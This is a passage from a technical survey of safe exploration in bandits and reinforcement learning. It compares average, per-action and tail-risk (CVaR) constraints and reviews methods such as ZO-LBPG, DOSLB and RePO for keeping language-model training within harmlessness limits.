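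Roknilamouki and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated version of their intersection example. The collision-avoidance module was trained in advance, so the learner only had to learn to keep the car in its lane. With K′ = 2,000, regret grew more slowly than the number of episodes. The car never left its lane for any of the three values of K′ they tried. When they removed the other car, which made the action set star-convex, the algorithm also achieved sublinear regret without the first phase.

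The experiment doesn't test the theorem's conditions. For the experiment's six features, three steps per episode and ε = 0.1, the theorem requires K′ to be at least 19,000. The simulated actions lie on a grid with spacing 1/8, so they don't include every action near the safe one. The algorithm may therefore need much less exploration than the theorem requires, but one small simulation is weak evidence for that.

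All of these results assume linear costs, even under the Local Point Assumption, which allows a more irregular set of actions.

### Changing a policy in small steps

Algorithms such as S-OPS keep track of every state and action. This isn't feasible for a language model, where each possible conversation is a different state, so training adjusts the parameters θ of a policy instead. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies how to keep every policy within the limits during training.

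In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's responses, and training adjusts the model to produce responses they prefer. Here the reward is helpfulness, and each constraint sets a minimum for the expected total harmlessness score over a conversation, with a discount factor that gives later steps less weight. This is an expected constraint, averaged over prompts and responses, so a model that satisfies it can still give some harmful responses.

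The algorithm, ZO-LBPG, starts from a policy known to satisfy the constraints. It then maximises

(helpfulness) + η · Σ log(margin), summed over the constraints,

where each margin is the harmlessness score minus its floor. The second term is a log barrier. As a margin approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so the barrier pushes the policy away from the boundary more and more strongly. With η = 0.01, losing a small amount of margin costs 50 times as much at a margin of 0.01 as at a margin of 0.5.

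The barrier alone doesn't guarantee safety, because a large step could jump straight over the boundary. ZO-LBPG therefore limits the length of each step to at most

α / ( √(Mα) + 2b ).

Here α is a pessimistic estimate of a margin, b is an upper bound on how fast that margin changes in the direction of the step, and M limits how quickly this rate can itself change. The formula gives a length for each constraint, and the smallest applies. Over a step of length u, the margin falls by at most bu + Mu²/2, which the formula keeps at or below α/2, so no margin can lose more than half its value in one step.

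The term with M is needed because a policy's behaviour is a nonlinear function of its parameters. In the earlier two-arm example, the second arm costs 0.8, the safe arm costs nothing and the limit on average cost is 0.2. If the policy plays the second arm with probability σ(θ), the logistic curve, and starts at θ = −4, that probability is 1.8 percent and the average cost is 0.014. The curve is almost flat there, so extending its slope to θ = 0 gives a cost of only 0.07, while the true cost at θ = 0 is 0.40, twice the limit.

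Setting M to zero in this example would allow a step of about 6.6, which would raise the cost to 0.74. The correct M allows a step of about 1.3, which raises the cost only to about 0.05. The learner would not need this correction if it adjusted the probability directly, because the average cost is linear in the probability, just as total cost is linear in the occupancy measure.

Long conversations require even smaller parameter updates, because each update affects every step of the conversation. The bound on M grows as 1/(1 − discount factor)², which is about 44 when the discount factor is 0.85 and 10,000 when it is 0.99.

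#### What the guarantee requires

ZO-LBPG has to estimate everything from yes-or-no judgments. People judge whether individual responses are acceptable, and the method uses these judgments to estimate the margins. People also compare responses from the current policy with responses from slightly altered versions of it, which shows how changing the parameters affects helpfulness and harmlessness. Because people see the altered policies' responses, those policies must satisfy the constraints too.

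Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, all of these policies satisfy every constraint throughout training. They assume that at every point near the boundary, some direction increases all the small margins at once. The guaranteed margin is cη for the policies the algorithm moves through and cη/2 for the altered ones. The constant c shrinks exponentially with the number of constraints. Even in the most favourable case, it is about 0.08 for one constraint and about 0.00001 for three.

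The amount of feedback required is also very large. To get within about ε of the best helpfulness with d parameters, the number of judgments is of order

1/ε⁸ + d⁵/ε⁷.

That is about 300 billion for ε = 0.1 and only eight parameters, ignoring constants and logarithms. The first term doesn't depend on d, but the second is much larger here.

In experiments, ZO-LBPG satisfied the constraints with far less feedback than this. Chen, Huang and colleagues compared it with a primal-dual method, which raises a penalty when a constraint is violated and lowers it when there is slack. On a simulated problem with six states and three constraints, about two thirds of the primal-dual method's policies violated a constraint and none of ZO-LBPG's did, although ZO-LBPG's final reward was lower.

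They also tested both methods on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, over three runs of 300 updates:

| | ZO-LBPG | Primal-dual method |
|---|---|---|
| Policies that broke the constraint | None | 43.5% |
| Smallest estimated margin | +0.025 | −0.51 |
| Final helpfulness, from a start of 2.39 | 2.74 | 2.94 |

Staying within the limit meant losing about a third of the primal-dual method's gain in helpfulness. The test adjusted only eight parameters, and other models simulated all the human judgments, up to about 157 million per run.

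## When to constrain the average and when to constrain every action

A language model can meet a minimum level of average harmlessness and still give some people harmful answers. Whether that is acceptable depends on what kind of harm the cost measures, who suffers it, and whether the learner has a safer way to gather the information it needs.

### What the choice depends on

A constraint on the average lets a low cost in one round offset a high cost in another. This is sometimes appropriate. *On Kernelized Multi-Armed Bandits with Constraints* (Zhou and Ji, 2022) gives the example of a wireless transmitter with a limit on its average energy use, which can use more energy later if it uses less now. Side effects are different, because one patient having none doesn't help another who has a severe one.

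Offsetting also fails when a single bad action is irreversible. As Liaw and Plaut point out in *Learning When Not to Learn* (2026), a self-driving car cannot make up for a deadly crash by driving more safely afterwards.

Even when harms are reversible and add up, an average describes what one person experiences only if that person faces many rounds. Suppose that in each round a policy has a 25% chance of choosing an action with a cost of 0.6 and otherwise chooses an action with no cost, so the average cost is 0.15. Over 100 rounds, one person's average will usually be between 0.10 and 0.20, but someone who faces a single round has a cost of either 0.6 or zero.

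How much the stricter constraint hinders the learner also matters. With linear costs and a star-convex action set, the learner can move safely towards the best action, so a per-action constraint mainly slows learning. With unrelated arms, or a cost like the bump, the learner may have to stay with the safe action forever. Even so, that doesn't make it acceptable to constrain only the average. If the harm is irreversible and no safe action reveals anything about it, the evidence has to come from another source, such as a simulator or animal studies.

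| | Notification fatigue | Drug dosing | Vehicle collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do low costs make up for high ones? | Mostly, for the same user | Not between patients | No |
| Is the harm reversible? | Usually | Sometimes | Often not |
| Who bears it? | The user, repeatedly | A different patient each time | Passengers and bystanders |
| How often do decisions repeat? | Many times per user | A few times per patient | Many times per second |
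| Is there a safe route outward? | Not for a single notification | Often, through small doses | Not always |
| Suitable constraint | Average for each user | Every dose | Every action and the whole trip |

Suppose each notification an app sends has an annoyance cost of 0.6 and the limit is 0.15. A per-action constraint forbids all notifications. An expected constraint allows one at up to a quarter of the opportunities, which is a sensible way to limit fatigue because fatigue depends on how often notifications arrive. But the average has to be taken for each user, since an average of two per day across 1,000 users would allow the app to send 20 a day to 100 of them and none to the rest. A daily cap is also useful, because random sending can put many notifications on the same day and an annoyed user may turn them off for good.

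A per-action constraint is the natural choice for drug dosing because each patient bears the risk of their own dose, some side effects are permanent, and investigators can often raise the dose gradually. If a side effect builds up over a course of treatment, the patient also needs a limit on the total for the course.

A car's controller makes so many decisions that even a strict per-action limit may be too weak. If it makes ten decisions a second and each may carry a one-in-a-million risk of collision, the risk over an hour can reach about 3.5 percent, so the whole trip needs a limit too. The controller also can't estimate such small risks by trial and error on the road, because showing with 95 percent confidence that a risk is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a collision.

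### The dispute over the expected constraint

There are strong practical reasons to use the expected constraint. It allows higher rewards, as in the two-arm example, and it works for arbitrary actions because the learner can always mix an unknown action with the safe one. Hu and colleagues' √T regret for nonlinear costs relies on such mixtures. The expected constraint is also easier to implement. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that many methods limit the expected cost because keeping the cost of every possible response below a limit is hard with neural networks.

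There is also a moral argument for constraining the average. In the kidney example, giving the impaired patient a full dose with probability 0.6 carries a 30 percent risk, and so does giving 60 percent of a full dose for certain. If only each patient's risk as assessed before treatment matters, there is no reason to prefer one over the other.

But the doctor knows the result of the draw before giving the drug, and so knowingly gives six patients in ten a dose with a 50 percent risk when the limit is 30 percent. A patient may have agreed to the lottery beforehand, but could reasonably want to withdraw after drawing the riskier dose.

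The two treatments also stop being equivalent if the cost measures severity and harm rises faster than the cost. Suppose harm is the square of a toxicity score. A score of 0.5 with probability 0.6 (and zero otherwise) has the same average as a certain score of 0.3, but its expected harm is 0.15 instead of 0.09. The designer can fix this by averaging the harm instead of the score, so part of the dispute is about whether the cost function measures the right thing.

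Slack for one patient can also offset harm to another. The standard solution is to apply the constraint separately in each context, as Hu and colleagues do, but this works only for differences that the context records. If the trial didn't measure kidney function, the 30 percent limit could allow a full dose for everyone, because the majority with healthy kidneys would bring down the average risk. The per-action constraint has the same weakness, because its mean cost also averages over everything the context omits.

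Safe mixing also needs a known upper bound on the cost. In the two-arm example, the learner could try the second arm with probability 0.2 only because it knew that the cost was at most 1. If the cost could be as high as 1,000, the probability would fall to one in 5,000. With no upper bound, it would be zero. Liaw and Plaut note that earlier guarantees with a safe fallback action generally depend on bounded violations and a known safety gap, so they don't carry over to catastrophes.

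### Limiting the total violation

Instead of preventing every violation, a learner can keep their total small. There are two ways to add them up:

Σ max( 0, c(x_t) − τ ) or max( 0, Σ (c(x_t) − τ) ).

The left-hand formula adds up only the amounts by which costs exceed the limit, while the right-hand one lets costs below the limit offset those excesses. With costs of 0.9 and 0.1 and a limit of 0.5, the left-hand total is 0.4 and the right-hand total is zero. *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* says the right-hand formula lets a learner "bank" safety in one round and use it in another.

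Even the left-hand formula can miss over-limit actions if costs are first averaged over the learner's random choice of action. *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (2025) adds up the excess in the average cost of the learner's randomised strategy. In the two-arm example, the strategy that plays the second arm a quarter of the time has no excess by this measure, but counting the arms actually played gives a total excess of about 150 over 1,000 rounds.

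#### Linear costs

Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), in *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits*, count every excess over the safety limit. Their algorithm, DOSLB, chooses the action with the highest optimistic reward estimate among all actions that might be safe. It doesn't need to know a safe action in advance. The costs and rewards must be linear, and the available actions must form a bounded region with flat sides.

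Total violation then grows as √T, but most of it comes from small excesses. For any fixed tolerance ε, the total excess above τ + ε grows only as log²T, and so does regret. For a million rounds, ignoring constants, √T is 1,000 and log²T is about 190.

No algorithm can keep both regret and total violation below order √T on every problem, even if every wrong candidate for the best action is clearly worse or clearly unsafe. The learner can locate the boundary of the safe region only to within about 1/√T, so in each round it either stays short of the boundary and loses about 1/√T in reward, or crosses it and violates the constraint by a similar amount.

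DOSLB is hard to compute. *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* presents a faster method that draws several random models in each round and acts on the most promising one. It needs only a convex action set with at least one safe action, and its regret and total violation are both of order √(d³T).

Chen and colleagues defend soft limits with the example of a drug that lowers a liver-function score. Experts may limit the drop to a certain size, but a slightly larger drop has practically the same effect on the patient. Chen and colleagues add that a limit on the mean already lets some patients have harmful side effects, so a slightly higher mean changes little if extreme outcomes are rare.

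This is convincing when the limit has a margin of safety built in. It is less convincing when the learner has only a bound on the total excess, because a total of 10 could mean 1,000 patients over the limit by 0.01 each or 20 patients over it by 0.5 each. The result with the tolerance ε is more useful here because it shows that large excesses are rare over a long run.

#### Nonlinear costs

A soft limit also lets the learner get past the bump, because the two plays of action 1 it needs add at most 1.2 to the total violation.

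Zhou and Ji give a general primal-dual method for nonlinear reward and cost functions. In each round, the learner plays the action with the highest estimated reward minus the current penalty times the estimated cost. The method needs bounds on the norms of both functions, and some randomised policy must have an average cost strictly below the limit. However, the learner doesn't need to start with a safe action.

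For very smooth functions, regret and total violation are both close to √T. Aiming for a slightly lower limit can reduce the total violation to zero, but it increases regret. In Zhou and Ji's total, though, rounds below the limit offset rounds above it, which suits the transmitter's energy budget but would be wrong for patients.

### Limiting observed costs and the worst cases

Dragazis and Pacchiano limit the observed cost instead of its mean, in a model where a known dose-effect curve scales both the mean and the noise. Their d√T regret bound contains a factor of 1 + b/τ, where b bounds the mean effects and τ is the cost limit, so the regret bound becomes weak when τ is very low.

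They also tried the method on NASA data from lithium-ion batteries, with current as the dose, change in voltage as the reward and temperature as the cost. They fitted a linear model to about half the data and used it as the truth to compare against, so the test doesn't show what happens when the linear model is wrong.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) reflects both how large the worst costs are and how often they occur, because it averages the cost over a chosen share of the worst cases. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, describe a policy that incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. The mean is 10, well within a budget of 25, but the CVaR for the worst 10 percent is 100. If the ten bad episodes cost 200 each, the mean would be 20, still within budget, and the same share of episodes would exceed the budget, but the CVaR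 would double to 200.

A CVaR constraint relies on little data because the worst cases are rare. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) calculates that a CVaR constraint on the worst share ε of N samples effectively uses about εN of them. With 100 episodes, a limit on the worst 10 percent rests on ten episodes. Limiting CVaR also doesn't keep every episode within the budget, because CVaR is still an average over the worst episodes.

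#### Does a limit on the mean control the worst cases?

Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms that limit the mean cost, using simulated robots that have to reach goals while avoiding hazards. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes with a budget of 25. On the one task where they tested all five, the results were:

| Algorithm | Mean reward | Mean cost | CVaR, worst 10 percent |
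|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

Across three navigation tasks, the CVaR was 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. This is weaker evidence against mean constraints than it seems, because the algorithms met the mean constraint they were designed to enforce in only one of the nine combinations of algorithm and task (CPO on one task).

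*BCPPO* (2026) better shows how often the constraint itself is the problem. Of 175 trained policies, 18 had a mean within the limit but a CVaR above it. Most combinations of method and task did not show this pattern.

Stricter constraints don't always help. Tetteh and Fleming tested four kinds of constraint on navigation, some aimed directly at the worst episodes. As the penalties increased, reward fell towards zero while the CVaR stayed above about 130. On two tasks where a simulated robot had to move without exceeding a speed limit, several methods brought the CVaR within the budget and kept the reward high, including ordinary mean constraints with a reduced limit.

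Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the worst cases are controllable when the policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. In navigation, safe episodes either were rare or earned little. This explanation fits the results, but they observed the pattern after training and did not test it on new tasks.

### Abstaining, or learning somewhere else

When one mistake can be catastrophic, the learner may do better to decline unfamiliar cases. In Liaw and Plaut's model, the learner sees an input and either commits to an existing policy or abstains. Abstaining earns zero and provides no information. Committing earns at most 1 on average but can lose any amount. The model assumes that committing is worthwhile on a known typical input and that the reward for committing changes at a rate of at most L as inputs move away from that one.

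Liaw and Plaut prove that some caution is necessary, because a learner that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret if very unusual inputs are common enough. But no learner, however cautious, can guarantee sublinear regret if every input's distance from the typical one grows with T.

Their algorithm abstains whenever an input is further than about log T from the typical one. It divides the remaining region into small cells and commits in each cell until the data show that committing there is harmful. For n features and a fixed distribution of inputs, regret is of order

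T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (log T)^(n+1) + T · P(distance ≥ log T),

apart from factors that depend on L and the noise. This is sublinear, but it is a weak bound. Even with one feature, and ignoring constants, the first term alone is larger than T until there are about 25 million rounds. A learner that always abstained would lose at most T.

The algorithm also can't avoid all harm, because it has to commit in a harmful cell to discover that the cell is harmful. With L = 1 and 10,000 rounds, one commitment can have a mean loss of about 9. That is tolerable over a run of that length, but if a loss of 9 represents a death, the method offers no protection, and its "trusted region" would have to be much smaller.

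Exploring in a simulator hurts nobody, so the limits can apply only to the action that the learner finally recommends. *Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2022) takes this approach. With probability at least 1 − δ, the recommended action's reward is within ε of the best safe action's, and the action exceeds no limit by more than ε. The method assumes linear rewards and costs.

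This freedom also reduces the data needed, because the learner can stop estimating an action's reward once the action is clearly unsafe, and can stop checking its safety once it is clearly worse than a known safe action. For a car, the remaining danger is that the simulator differs from the road.

### When average safety hides unsafe answers

The most direct comparisons between average and stricter constraints come from language-model training. The usual method, Safe RLHF, trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then limits the average harm score over prompts and responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical guarantee that the trained model meets this limit, but the limit still applies only to the average harm score.

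A constraint on the average lets very safe responses offset unsafe ones, a problem that Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. Suppose a response counts as safe if its cost is at most zero. A model whose responses to two prompts have costs of −10 and +5 has an average cost of −2.5, so it meets the limit even though the second response is unsafe. In one of their experiments, the starting model already met the average limit while nearly half its responses were unsafe. Further training with the average constraint did not make it safer.

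Their method, RePO, penalises only the part of each cost above zero. Making a safe answer even safer therefore earns nothing that could offset an unsafe one. They compared it with Safe RLHF on two models:

| Model and method | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
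| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

GPT-4 judged answers to a largely different set of prompts, so the two safety columns are not directly comparable. The third row clearly shows compensation, with an average cost far below the limit of zero even though nearly a quarter of the responses are unsafe. RePO does better on every measure, but some of the improvement may come from a stronger penalty overall, since its average cost is also lower. RePO doesn't guarantee that every response is safe either.

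In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that better separates the two explanations. Their method, RAD, compares the model's whole distribution of costs with its distribution before safety training, and can give more weight to the most harmful responses. They trained Qwen2.5-3B three times with each version. With CVaR weights, 97 percent of RAD's responses were safe, compared with 93 percent for Safe RLHF. Its average cost was higher, so a lower average can't explain the improvement.

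The weights matter a great deal. With equal weights, 92 percent of responses were safe, no better than Safe RLHF. One likely reason is that RAD's constraint adds up improvements across the distribution without subtracting the places where costs have risen, so with equal weights, improvements in some places can still compensate for higher costs in others.

The CVaR version was also less helpful than Safe RLHF, according to the reward model. Its safety advantage was smaller on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. GPT-4o-mini judged its answers less harmful than Safe RLHF's on 29 percent of prompts and more harmful on 25 percent, with ties on the rest. This four-point difference is small compared with the variation between training runs.

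Weighting the worst responses over all prompts may still neglect a rare kind of prompt. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an objective computed separately for each prompt, over the worst fraction of its responses. This is like applying the constraint to each patient in a trial, except that it also limits how much good answers to a prompt can offset bad ones.

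Any limit on individual responses depends heavily on where the cost model sets its zero point. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF's cost model learns from comparisons between pairs of responses, so it can give a safe response a positive cost just because that response is slightly more harmful than another safe one. A method like RePO would then penalise the safe response. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* instead trains its cost model on labels that classify each response as safe or unsafe.
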